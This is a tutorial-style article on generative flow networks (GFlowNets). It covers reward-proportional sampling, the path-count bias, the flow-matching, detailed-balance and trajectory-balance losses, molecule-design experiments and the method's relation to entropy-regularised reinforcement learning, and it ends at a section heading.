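# Sampling in Proportion to Reward with Generative Flow Networks

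## What it means to sample in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object one piece at a time, picking each piece at random with probabilities it has learned. Researchers train it so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to a reward, a positive number that measures how good the object is. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and applied it mainly to designing drug molecules. Later uses include causal discovery, reconstructing evolutionary trees and fine-tuning language models.

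Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) use toy bricks to explain the idea in a tutorial. A builder adds one brick at a time, and the finished construction earns more reward the more it looks like a boat. The aim is a procedure that can produce all the boat-like constructions, not just the most boat-like one.

### Two aims and three objects

Suppose there are only three objects, A, B and C, with rewards of 5, 4 and 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The best it can do here is to produce A every time, for an average reward of 5. Producing B even once would lower the average.

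If A, B and C have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, sampling in proportion to reward produces A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The average reward is 4.2, compared with 5 for a maximiser that always produces A, but the sampler also produces B, which is nearly as good. This variety matters when the samples go to a laboratory as a batch, because if A has a hidden defect, every sample in a batch of only A will have it.

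The sampler should produce each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R is the reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. These probabilities form a target distribution, the distribution that is optimal under a training objective. Maximisation also has a target distribution, which puts all the probability on the object with the highest reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If PPO receives a reward only for the finished object and no bonus for randomness, its optimum is to always produce the object with the highest R, so better training won't make it sample in proportion to R.

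### The partition function

The sum Z is called the partition function, and it is quick to compute for three objects. The molecule task of Bengio and colleagues has up to 10^16 states. Its reward is based on docking, in which a program fits a small molecule into a pocket of a protein and estimates how tightly it binds. Adding up 10^16 scores at a million a second would take more than 300 years. For text, the sum would have far more terms, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens.

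So in most spaces of interest, we can't compute Z by summation, and we can't say what probability a given object should have. We can still score any single object, and we can compare any two because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. For example, A should be 5/4 times as likely as B whatever else the space contains. Methods for this problem must either rely on such comparisons or learn an estimate of Z during training, as with some GFlowNet training losses.

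### The reward exponent

Practitioners usually raise the reward to a power β before they sample, so that the target becomes R(x)^β divided by the sum of all the R^β. For the three objects this gives:

| β | A (reward 5) | B (reward 4) | C (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90.3% | 9.7% | under 0.001% |
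| 20 | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.001% |

At β = 0 the reward has no influence, and at β = 1 the target is proportional to R itself. As β grows without limit, the target approaches pure maximisation, with objects tied for the top reward sharing the probability equally. A claim about "proportional sampling" therefore means little without the value of β.

A β above 1 is useful because bad objects usually outnumber good ones. Suppose we add a thousand bad objects with a reward of 0.1 each to the three. Their rewards sum to 100, so Z rises to 110 and A and B together make up only 8% of the draws. With β = 4, the thousand objects contribute almost nothing, and A and B again make up 99.9%. Bengio and colleagues trained their molecule sampler with both R and R^4, and the exponent shifted the sampled molecules towards higher scores, as expected. The table shows that raising β also lowers B's share relative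 to A's.

### Two meanings of "proportional to reward"

"Sampling in proportion to reward" can mean sampling in proportion to R or to exp(r/λ), depending on the author. If r is the logarithm of R, these differ only in notation, since exp(r/λ) equals R^(1/λ), with 1/λ in place of β. (The λ comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, where it is the weight of a bonus for randomness.) But some authors treat a scorer's raw output as R and others treat it as r, which gives different distributions.

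If the earlier scores of 5, 4 and 1 are values of R, A is 1.25 times as likely as B. If they are values of r and λ = 1, A has a probability of 72%, B 27% and C 1%. Lowering λ to 0.1 makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. Doubling every score sharpens the target if the scores are r but has no effect if they are R. Adding 10 to every score flattens the target only if the scores are R, and has no effect on it otherwise.

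Both readings occur in recent work on language models. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, want an answer with twice the score to appear twice as often. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from a target of exp(βr) with β set to 15 and describe the result as sampling "in proportion to their rewards". A one-unit gap in the score then multiplies the odds by about 3.3 million. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out a more extreme case. With λ = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than 10^43 times as likely, which is practically the same as maximising the score.

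### Walking between objects or building them afresh

Statisticians could sample from R(x)/Z without knowing Z long before GFlowNets existed. Their standard method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes a small change to the current object at each step, such as swapping one fragment of a molecule. In the simplest version, it accepts every change that raises the reward and accepts a change that lowers the reward with probability R(new)/R(old). If it runs long enough, it visits each object with a frequency proportional to its reward.

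The walk may need to run for a very long time when the reward has several modes. A mode is a group of similar objects with high reward, separated from other such groups by objects with low reward. What counts as similar is partly a choice. For molecules, Bengio and colleagues count each distinct core structure above a score threshold as one mode. Suppose that A and B lie in different modes and that the only route between them runs through nine objects with a reward of 0.001. From A, the walk accepts a step onto this route once in 5,000 attempts, and nine times out of ten it then returns to A before it reaches B. One crossing therefore takes about 50,000 attempts. The review *MCMC for multi-modal distributions* (2025) gives the general result that, for chains that make only local moves, a standard measure of how readily the chain crosses between modes falls exponentially with the distance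 between them.

Bengio and colleagues saw the effect on a four-dimensional grid with sixteen modes near its corners. As they lowered the reward between the corners from 0.1 to 0.001, their Markov chain took much longer to visit every mode, while the GFlowNet took only slightly longer.

A GFlowNet is an amortised sampler, meaning that it does the work of searching once, during training, and then draws each sample in a single pass. It builds every object from scratch, so it can produce B immediately after A without crossing the low-reward region between them. Its successive samples are independent, unlike neighbouring steps of a Markov chain, which resemble each other. *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Carter, Elvira and Whitammer, 2026) describes the gain as good samples for less computation at sampling time than methods without training would need.

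Training can take a lot of computation, though. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) presents a trained sampler that is far more efficient than other neural samplers but was still slower in wall-clock time than parallel tempering. Parallel tempering is a form of MCMC that runs chains on a series of distributions leading from an easy one to the target, and swaps states between them (Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues, *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports*, 2025). Amortising makes most sense for someone who needs many samples, or samples from many related targets.

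Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, concede that training would be as intractable as MCMC if the modes shared no structure, because the network could not use the modes it had seen to predict where to find new ones. Shared structure doesn't guarantee success, however. da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, report that GFlowNets explore too little and often fail on simple distributions with several modes, even when the space is fairly small.

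### Mode collapse and the two KL divergences

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few modes even though others are as good. Sometimes the target distribution is narrow, so even a perfectly trained model collapses. In other cases the target is broad, but the trained model fails to match it. These two causes need different remedies, and papers do not always distinguish them.

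Sinha and colleagues describe how plain reward maximisation can cause collapse even among equally good answers. During training, each answer gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Of two equally good answers, the more likely one therefore gets the larger push, and its lead grows. This requires some worse answers, which real tasks supply, because if every possible answer had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

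To say how far a sampler π is from its target p, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

- Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/π(x)]. This is an average over draws from the target, and it becomes infinite if the sampler never produces something that the target contains.
- Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) log [π(x)/p(x)]. This is an average over the sampler's own draws, so an object that the sampler never produces adds nothing to the sum.

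Both are zero only when the sampler matches the target exactly. With the target of 50%, 40% and 10%, a sampler that always produces A has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A sampler that drops only C, and keeps A and B in their proper ratio, also has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL is 0.11. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, overstates the difference when it says that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. The omitted objects add nothing to the reverse KL, but the excess probability on A raises it to 0.69.

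In practice, reverse KL is often the only option. Forward KL needs draws from the target, which are unavailable, while reverse KL needs only draws from the sampler, and the unknown log Z enters it as a constant. Zhu and colleagues choose reverse KL because it doesn't need draws from the target.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the direction of the KL divergence causes collapse, because policy-gradient training implicitly minimises a reverse KL and so inherits its mode-seeking behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They argue that labels such as "mode-seeking" hold when the sampler is too simple to fit the target, as when a single bell curve has to imitate two. In their account, a flexible model can fit the target under either direction, so the result depends on whether the target has several modes. Their view seems better supported, at least for weak regularisation. *Beyond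 Mode Collapse* itself notes that the target shrinks to a single point on the best answer as λ goes to zero, and a model that fits such a target perfectly has collapsed whichever divergence it was trained to minimise.

### When the reward is wrong

The docking score used so far is a proxy reward, a computable score used in place of what the designer wants. It is part of a chain of proxies. Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict docking scores, because docking is slow. Docking is itself a substitute for tests on cells and animals, and those tests are a substitute for measuring the drug's effect in patients. Bengio and colleagues note that a realistic reward would also have to cover toxicity and whether anyone can synthesise the molecule.

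An exploited peak is a region where the proxy reward is high but the true value is low. Docking has well-documented examples. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that as chemists search larger libraries, rare molecules that exploit flaws in the scoring function can come to dominate the top of the list. The study tested 128 high-ranking molecules against a bacterial enzyme. Other scoring methods had marked 39 of them as likely artefacts, and none of those 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, compared with 57% of the other 89 that did.

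Suppose that A's reward of 5 is an artefact and its true value is zero, while B is as good as its score. The maximiser produces something useless every time. The proportional sampler at β = 1 produces A half the time and B 40% of the time, so a batch of ten will very probably include B. At β = 10, about 90% of the draws are useless. The number of artefacts matters too, because a thousand like A would make B rare even at β = 1.

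Some researchers regard GFlowNets as a distinct method, needed because the same object can be built in many different orders, which makes earlier methods sample in the wrong proportions. Others hold that GFlowNets are entropy-regularised reinforcement learning in different notation, with the same optimal policy once each building step carries a suitable reward. Some also hope that proportional sampling protects against a wrong reward, because a varied batch is more likely to include objects that are actually valuable. Sceptics reply that the sampler still gives the highest probability to the objects with the highest wrong reward, so only a better reward removes the error.

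## The case for flow networks as a distinct method

Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues, who introduced GFlowNets in 2021, regard them as a new method rather than a variant of reinforcement learning. In *Generative Flow Networks*, Yoshua Bengio places them somewhere between reinforcement learning, generative models and energy-based modelling, and says he has rarely felt so enthusiastic about a new research direction. The group's main argument is that earlier methods gave an object extra probability for every order in which a builder could assemble it.

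### Many ways to build one object

Suppose a builder starts with an empty set, adds the letters a and b one at a time, and may stop once the set holds at least one letter. The possible objects are {a}, {b} and {a,b}. If their rewards are 1, 1 and 2, a proportional sampler should produce them with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. There is only one way to build {a} or {b}, but there are two ways to build {a,b}, because either letter can come first.

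A natural approach is to value each partial object by the total reward that the builder can still reach from it, and to choose each step in proportion to these values. Lars Buesing and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2019. From {a}, the builder can stop for a reward of 1 or go on to {a,b} for a reward of 2, so {a} has a value of 3, and so does {b}. The builder therefore picks either letter first with probability 1/2. It then stops with probability 1/3 or adds the other letter with probability 2/3. This gives:

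- {a}: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- {b}: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- {a,b}: 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3

So {a,b} appears four times as often as {a}, when it should appear only twice as often. The values of {a} and {b} add up to 6, although the three rewards add up to 4, because the reward of {a,b} counts toward both values.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this method samples x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of orders in which a builder can assemble x. They argue that soft Q-learning, a form of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, has the same fault. It samples each trajectory, the sequence of steps that builds an object, with probability proportional to the object's reward. An object's probability is the sum over all its trajectories, so if two objects have equal reward, the one with more trajectories is sampled more often.

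The bias grows quickly with size. A chain of eight different fragments has 128 building orders if the builder can start anywhere and extend the chain at either end. The naive method would produce it 128 times as often as a single fragment with the same reward. A set of ten letters has 3,628,800 building orders. A high reward exponent makes the bias less important but doesn't remove it. At β = 10, a factor of 128 has the same effect as a reward about 1.6 times as high.

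None of this matters when every object has exactly one building order, as with text that a model writes from left to right. Then n(x) is always 1, and Bengio and colleagues agree that the earlier methods sample correctly. Their case for flow networks rests on sets, molecules and other graphs, which can be built in more than one order.

### Flows instead of path counts

Bengio and colleagues picture the building process as a network of water pipes, with one pipe for each possible step. Water enters at the empty set. Each finished object drains an amount of water equal to its reward, and inflow equals outflow at every state. The builder chooses each step with probability proportional to the flow through its pipe.

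In the example, 2 units must drain at {a,b}. Suppose 1 unit arrives from {a} and 1 from {b}. Then {a} and {b} must each receive 2 units, 1 to drain and 1 to pass on, so the flow at the start is 4. The builder picks each letter first with probability 2/4, and from there it stops with probability 1/2. It therefore produces {a} and {b} with probability 1/4 each, and {a,b} with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which matches the target distribution.

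The naive method gave {a} a value of 3, but the flow through {a} is 2 because it counts only the part of {a,b}'s reward that arrives through {a}. *GFlowNet Foundations* describes the flow through a state as a weighted sum of the rewards reachable from it, with weights that prevent double counting.

In general, write F(s→s′) for the flow along the step from s to s′, and F(s) for the total flow through s. The flow equations require, for every state s′ except the start:

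Σ F(s→s′) = R(s′) + Σ F(s′→s″)

The left side sums over the parents of s′, the states one step before it. The right side sums over its children, the states one step after it, and R(s′) is zero if s′ is not a finished object. The forward policy, which gives the probability of each next building step, is P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′)/F(s).

The proof that this policy samples in proportion to reward uses induction to show that the builder passes through any state s with probability F(s)/F(s₀), where s₀ is the start. This holds at the start, where the probability is 1. Suppose it holds for all the parents of s′. The builder reaches each parent s with probability F(s)/F(s₀) and then moves to s′ with probability F(s→s′)/F(s), so it reaches s′ through s with probability F(s→s′)/F(s₀). Summing over the parents gives F(s′)/F(s₀), so the claim holds for s′ too. Because construction never returns to an earlier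 state, the induction covers every state.

At a finished object x, the builder stops with probability R(x)/F(x). It therefore produces x with probability F(x)/F(s₀) × R(x)/F(x) = R(x)/F(s₀), which does not depend on how many orders x can be built in. These probabilities must add up to 1, so F(s₀), the flow at the start, equals the sum of all the rewards. This sum is the partition function Z, which nobody could compute by summation.

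The rewards alone don't determine the flow. In the example, {a,b} could receive half a unit through {a} and one and a half through {b}. The flows through {a} and {b} would then be 1.5 and 2.5, and the three objects would still have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The backward policy P_B(s|s′), the probability that a builder who has reached s′ came from s, determines the split. *GFlowNet Foundations* shows that the designer can choose this policy freely. A simple choice is a uniform policy, which treats all parents of a state as equally likely. Each parent of {a,b} then has a backward probability of 1/2, as in the first solution.

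### Four training losses

A space of 10^16 states has too many flow equations to solve directly, so researchers train a neural network to satisfy them approximately on the states it visits. They have used four main losses, each the squared difference between the logarithms of two quantities that should be equal.

**Flow matching** is the loss of the 2021 paper. The network estimates the flow along each step, and the loss at a state s′ is:

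L_FM(s′) = ( log [ε + Σ F(s→s′)] − log [ε + R(s′) + Σ F(s′→s″)] )²

Suppose the network gets every flow in the example right except the one from {a} to {a,b}, which it sets to 2 instead of 1. Then {a} has an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 3, and {a,b} has an inflow of 3 and an outflow of 2. With ε = 0, the loss is about 0.16 at each of these two states and zero at {b}.

The logarithms are needed because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than flows near the end, so a plain squared difference would cause serious numerical problems. The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of a tiny number and gives less weight to errors in small flows. Bengio and colleagues set it close to the smallest possible reward. To stabilise training on molecules, they also multiplied the loss at the end of each trajectory by 10, because the rewards enter the network there.

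Flow matching removes the path-count bias, but it takes a lot of computation. The network must run once for each parent of a state to compute that state's inflow, and a molecule can have many parents.

**Detailed balance**, which *GFlowNet Foundations* introduced, avoids these sums. The network estimates the flow through each state, a forward policy and a backward policy. For each step, the flow that leaves s for s′ should equal the flow that arrives at s′ from s:

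L_DB(s→s′) = ( log [F(s) P_F(s′|s)] − log [F(s′) P_B(s|s′)] )²

When the builder stops, R(s) replaces the second product. In the example, the step from {a} to {a,b} balances because 2 × 1/2 = 2 × 1/2. The backward probabilities at each state must add up to 1, so the network cannot make an arbitrary forward policy satisfy this loss just by adjusting P_B. Every step can balance only if the flows are consistent, because summing the condition over all the parents of s′ gives back the flow equation.

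Both of these losses are local, so they can be slow to pass information back through a long construction. When the network discovers an object with an unexpectedly high reward, the first update corrects only the flow near that object. After that, the builder must revisit the preceding state each time before the correction can move another step toward the start. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the slow spread of rewards in temporal-difference learning, the reinforcement learning technique that inspired flow matching.

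**Trajectory balance** (TB) is their remedy. It applies a single condition to the whole trajectory τ, from the start to the finished object x:

L_TB(τ) = ( log [Z × Π P_F(s_t|s_{t−1})] − log [R(x) × Π P_B(s_{t−1}|s_t)] )²

Z is now a single learned number, and the network no longer has to estimate the flow through each state. Every step of the trajectory gets a training signal from the reward at once. With Z = 4, the forward policy found above and a uniform backward policy, the condition holds for all four trajectories:

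| Trajectory | Z × forward probability | Reward × backward probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, stop | 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| b, stop | 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| a, b, stop | 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| b, a, stop | 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

The naive policy fails this test whatever the value of Z. It follows "a, stop" with probability 1/6, which requires Z = 6, and "a, b, stop" with probability 1/3, which requires Z = 3. If we left the backward policy out of the formula, the second trajectory would require Z/3 = 2, so Z = 6 would satisfy both conditions and the naive policy would have zero loss. The backward factor of 1/2 therefore corrects for the two building orders.

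The general proof only requires summing the condition over all trajectories that end in x. The left side becomes Z times the total probability of producing x, and the right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those trajectories add up to 1. So the sampler produces x with probability R(x)/Z.

Whitammer and colleagues tested the loss on sequences of 120 bits, with 60 hidden target sequences. They had the model write from one to ten bits at each step, which changes the number of steps but not the objects or their rewards. Flow matching did worse on longer trajectories, as one would expect if information travels slowly, and also when each step offered a very large number of choices. TB matched the rewards best in every setting. On the 2021 molecule task, TB ran up to five times as fast as flow matching, mainly because it doesn't evaluate the parents, although the speedup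 was smaller on newer hardware.

The choice of backward policy affects the speed of training. With a fixed backward policy, only one forward policy minimises the loss, as *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) also notes. If the network learns both policies together, training can reach any of many solutions. Whitammer and colleagues found that learning both was much faster on a 64 × 64 grid, where the builder tended to take all its steps in one direction before the other. Such a policy is probably easier for a network to represent. For molecules they kept the uniform backward policy, because it is hard to build a network that gives consistent probabilities over a molecule's parents.

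The drawback of TB is noise. Two trajectories may share their first few steps but end at very different rewards, so the loss pulls the shared steps in different directions.

**Subtrajectory balance** is a compromise between detailed balance and TB. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, apply the balance condition to any stretch of a trajectory, from state s_m to a later state s_n:

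L_SubTB = ( log [F(s_m) × Π P_F] − log [F(s_n) × Π P_B] )²

A trajectory of eight steps contains 36 such stretches, and the loss is a weighted average over all of them. If a stretch of k steps has weight w^k, a w close to zero reduces the loss to detailed balance, which uses only single steps, and a very large w reduces it to TB, which uses only the whole trajectory. Averaging over the stretches adds little computation, because the network runs only once for each state.

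Madan and colleagues measured the noise on an 8 × 8 grid by comparing the gradient (the direction of the training update) from 64 trajectories with the gradient from 1,024. Detailed balance gave the most consistent gradients and TB the least consistent. In the middle of training, the small-batch subtrajectory gradient was closer than the small-batch TB gradient to the large-batch TB gradient. At that stage, the learned flows introduced some bias but removed enough noise to make up for it.

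On a harder version of the grid, with a reward of 0.0001 between the modes, trajectory balance missed some modes on every grid larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance still performed well. On proteins of 237 amino acids, the 100 best samples had a mean predicted score of 1.18 with subtrajectory balance, 0.76 with trajectory balance and 0.30 with flow matching.

Smaller gaps between losses warrant some caution. In a task of generating antimicrobial peptides, Madan and colleagues report a diversity of 42 for subtrajectory balance and 31 for TB, measured as the mean edit distance among the 100 best samples. Whitammer and colleagues had reported 18 for TB on the same task. The two papers' results for TB therefore differ by 13, which is more than the difference of 11 between the two losses in Madan and colleagues' results.

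| Loss | Where the condition applies | What the network estimates | What it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | One state | Flow along each step | Removed the path-count bias |
| Detailed balance | One step | State flows, forward and backward policies | Avoided sums over parents |
| Trajectory balance | A whole trajectory | Z, forward and backward policies | Passed the reward to early steps at once |
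| Subtrajectory balance | Any stretch of a trajectory | State flows, forward and backward policies | Reduced the noise of trajectory balance |

### Training on trajectories from other sources

All four losses allow off-policy training, or training on trajectories that the current policy did not produce. Ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate an average over the current policy's own trajectories, so they have to reweight data from other sources. A GFlowNet loss tests an equation that should hold for every trajectory, whatever its source, so it needs no reweighting. Bengio lists this among the method's conveniences in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*.

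This freedom is useful when, for example, a chemist already has a list of molecules with known scores. *GFlowNet Foundations* suggests starting from one of these molecules, using the backward policy to take it apart step by step, and training the network on the resulting trajectory in the forward direction. The network can then learn about high-reward molecules that it would rarely have found by itself.

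The main condition is full support, which means that every trajectory a correct sampler could follow must have some probability of appearing in the training data. The network must also be flexible enough to represent a correct flow, and training must reach the global minimum of the loss.

Without full support, wrong solutions can also have zero loss. In the example, suppose all the training trajectories start with the letter a and the backward policy is uniform. The TB loss is then zero whenever the builder stops at {a} half the times it gets there and Z times the probability of starting with a equals 2. The correct solution, with Z = 4 and a probability of 1/2, meets both conditions. So does Z = 2 with a probability of 1, which never produces {b}, and so does Z = 20 with a probability of 1/10, which starts with b nine times out of ten.

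For the same reason, *GFlowNet Foundations* warns against training only on a list of good objects. If every object on the list has the same high reward, the network could fit the data and still sample evenly from the whole space, including the bad objects. Mixing the list with trajectories that cover the rest of the space prevents this.

Full support is easy to achieve in theory. In the 2021 molecule experiments, the builder followed its own policy 95% of the time and took a random step 5% of the time, so every trajectory had some chance of appearing. But each state offered at least 100 actions, so random steps alone give a particular action a probability of at most 0.0005, and a particular eight-step construction a probability of at most about 4 × 10^-27. The training run covered a million molecules, so for almost all of the space the sampler depends on how well the network generalises from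 what it has seen. Bengio accepts that a GFlowNet, like reinforcement learning, needs an exploratory training policy to discover modes.

When the trajectories do come from the current policy, TB is less distinctive. Whitammer and colleagues show that, with Z known and the backward policy fixed, its average gradient for the forward policy is proportional to the gradient of a reverse KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories. This divergence is a standard objective in variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to an intractable one. On average, the two methods therefore update the policy in the same direction, though TB's gradient is less noisy close to the solution.

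### Symmetric graphs and continuous spaces

The flow equations correct for different building orders only if the network detects when two steps lead to the same state. For example, attaching a fourth identical atom to either end of a chain of three gives the same molecule, but a program will usually treat these as two separate actions. If each action has probability p, the true probability of reaching the new molecule is 2p, and a loss that uses p is wrong by a factor of two. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that ignoring such equivalent actions can lead to incorrect flows.

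*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) shows that the resulting errors are systematic. If the builder adds one atom at a time, the sampler produces too few symmetric molecules, and if it adds whole fragments, it uses symmetric fragments too often. More than half of the molecules in ZINC250k, a standard dataset, have some symmetry, so the errors matter in practice. Detecting equivalent actions at every step would be slow, but Kim and colleagues prove that for atom-by-atom construction the corrections cancel along the trajectory, except for one factor at the end. One therefore only needs to multiply the reward of the finished molecule by its number of symmetries. Fragments need a slightly different formula. A form of the path-count problem thus persisted in GFlowNets for several years, though correcting it takes little computation.

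The original theory also covered only discrete objects, but many problems involve continuous quantities, such as the angles between parts of a molecule. *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) extends the flow conditions to such spaces. Detailed balance and TB keep their form, with probability densities in place of probabilities. A rule called a Markov kernel replaces the network of discrete steps and describes which regions the builder can reach from each point. The theory requires that the builder can reach every region, that the number of steps has an upper limit, and that the densities refer to states, not to actions. An earlier attempt by another group replaced the sums in the flow equations with integrals, but Lahlou and colleagues found that it broke the first and third requirements. The third matters because the density of states can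 differ from the density of actions. If an action a moves a point from s to s + 2a, the new points are spread over twice the range of the actions, so their density is half as large. Leaving out this factor gives the wrong flows.

### The 2021 experiments

Bengio and colleagues first tested GFlowNets on the grid from the previous section, which is small enough to compute the target exactly. The builder starts in one corner of an n-dimensional grid, increases one coordinate at a time, and may stop anywhere. Most cells can be reached by many routes, so the path-count problem arises. There are 2^n modes, one near each corner. Each mode has a peak reward of about 2.5 and sits in a region where the reward is about 0.5. Everywhere else, the reward is a small background value.

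The main tests used a grid with four dimensions and eight positions in each, or 4,096 cells, and background rewards of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A lower background makes the modes harder to find but more important. Under the reward formula that Whitammer and colleagues give, the corner regions hold about a third of the target's probability when the background is 0.1, and 98% when it is 0.001.

The main measure was the L1 error, the average absolute difference between a cell's target probability and how often the sampler visits it. The GFlowNet reached a low error at all three background values. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler, the standard form of MCMC, needed exponentially more samples to reach a given error.

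PPO found all the modes faster than random sampling but much more slowly than the GFlowNet. To do even this well, it needed an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.5, far above the usual setting. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an entropy-regularised algorithm, did about as well as PPO or worse. Later work found that the comparison had given PPO and SAC a different target from the GFlowNet's. The comparison with MCMC does not have this problem, because Metropolis–Hastings has the same target as the GFlowNet.

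The molecule task was much larger, although Madan and colleagues put the number of states at 10^12, not 10^16. The builder joins up to eight fragments from a library of 72. The docking scores are for soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease, and the network that predicts them was trained on 300,000 molecules. Most scores lie between 0 and 10, and only 233 of the training molecules score above 8.

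Bengio and colleagues compared the GFlowNet with PPO and with MARS, an MCMC method designed for molecules. Each method could train on up to a million molecules. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with a score above 8, of which only 39 were in the original data. PPO's best molecules eventually stopped improving, while the GFlowNet and MARS kept finding better ones.

The GFlowNet's molecules were also more varied. To measure variety, Bengio and colleagues computed the 1,000 best molecules' average Tanimoto similarity for each method, which runs from 0 for molecules that share no structural features to 1 for molecules whose features all match. They also counted scaffolds, the core structures that define the modes.

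| Method | Mean similarity of the top 1,000 | Scaffolds with a score above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 0.44 | More than 1,500 |
| MARS | 0.59 | Fewer than 100 |
| PPO | 0.62 | Not given |

The comparison with MARS is more informative about whether a trained sampler moves between modes more easily than a Markov chain. MARS would converge to its target distribution if it ran long enough, so the gap in scaffolds mostly reflects how much each method found within the same budget. Bengio and colleagues also report better results than MARS over several rounds of design, in which new docking scores updated the reward after each batch.

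The result against PPO is harder to interpret. PPO's entropy weight was 0.5 on the grid but only 0.000001 on molecules, where it was therefore close to pure maximisation, which favours a narrow set of molecules. The two methods also used different reward exponents, 10 for the GFlowNet and 4 for PPO, because higher values didn't help PPO. The GFlowNet produced a more varied set of high-scoring molecules than a standard maximiser, but the experiment doesn't show whether a reinforcement learning algorithm would have done equally well with a larger entropy bonus and a correction for the number of building orders.

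## The case that flow networks are entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that a GFlowNet's forward policy is also the optimal policy of a reinforcement learning problem. The problem includes a bonus for randomness and a penalty whenever the builder enters a state that it could have reached in more than one way. Without this penalty, reinforcement learning favours objects that can be built in many orders, which is why earlier work treated the two methods as different.

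### Reward plus a bonus for randomness

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is also called soft reinforcement learning. Its bonus for randomness at a state s is λH, where H = −Σ π(s'|s) log π(s'|s) is the entropy of the policy's choice of next step. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same step, and log 2 (about 0.69) if it flips a fair coin between two steps. Over a whole trajectory, the policy tries to maximise the average of

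Σ [ r(s,s') + λH(π(·|s)) ]

where r(s,s') is the reward for the step from s to s'. When every step has a certain outcome, as in building objects, the best policy satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

- Q(s,s') = r(s,s') + V(s')
- V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,s')/λ)
- π(s'|s) = exp([Q(s,s') − V(s)]/λ)

Q(s,s') is the value of stepping to s' and acting optimally from then on, and V(s) is the value of being at s. The second line of the ordinary Bellman equations has the maximum of the Q-values, which the soft version approaches as λ goes to zero. With λ = 1 and two steps that both have Q = 0, V is log 2, which is the bonus for choosing at random. If one of the steps has Q = 10 instead, V is 10.00005, hardly more than the maximum.

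The first and third equations together give π(s'|s) = exp([r(s,s') + V(s') − V(s)]/λ). When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, the values of the intermediate states cancel, so each complete trajectory has a probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ). Both the old problem with building orders and its solution follow from this.

### Why the two methods seemed different

Suppose that λ = 1 and the builder gets a single reward of log R(x) when it stops at x. Each trajectory that ends in x then has probability proportional to R(x). Bengio and colleagues showed in 2021 that this gives the target distribution if every object has only one building order.

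It fails in the previous section's example, where the sets {a}, {b} and {a,b} have rewards of 1, 1 and 2. V({a,b}) is log 2, V({a}) and V({b}) are log(1 + 2) = log 3, and the value at the start is log 6. These are the logarithms of the earlier values that counted the reward of {a,b} twice, so the policy again produces {a,b} two thirds of the time instead of half.

*GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that the two methods agree only when every object has a single building order. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) recall in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that researchers long thought the connection was superficial in all other cases. They point out that the single-order condition was too strict even for the uncorrected reward, because the methods also agree when all objects have the same number of orders. For example, if a builder fills in six variables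 in any order, every complete assignment has 720 orders, and this shared factor cancels in the probabilities.

### A reward for each building step

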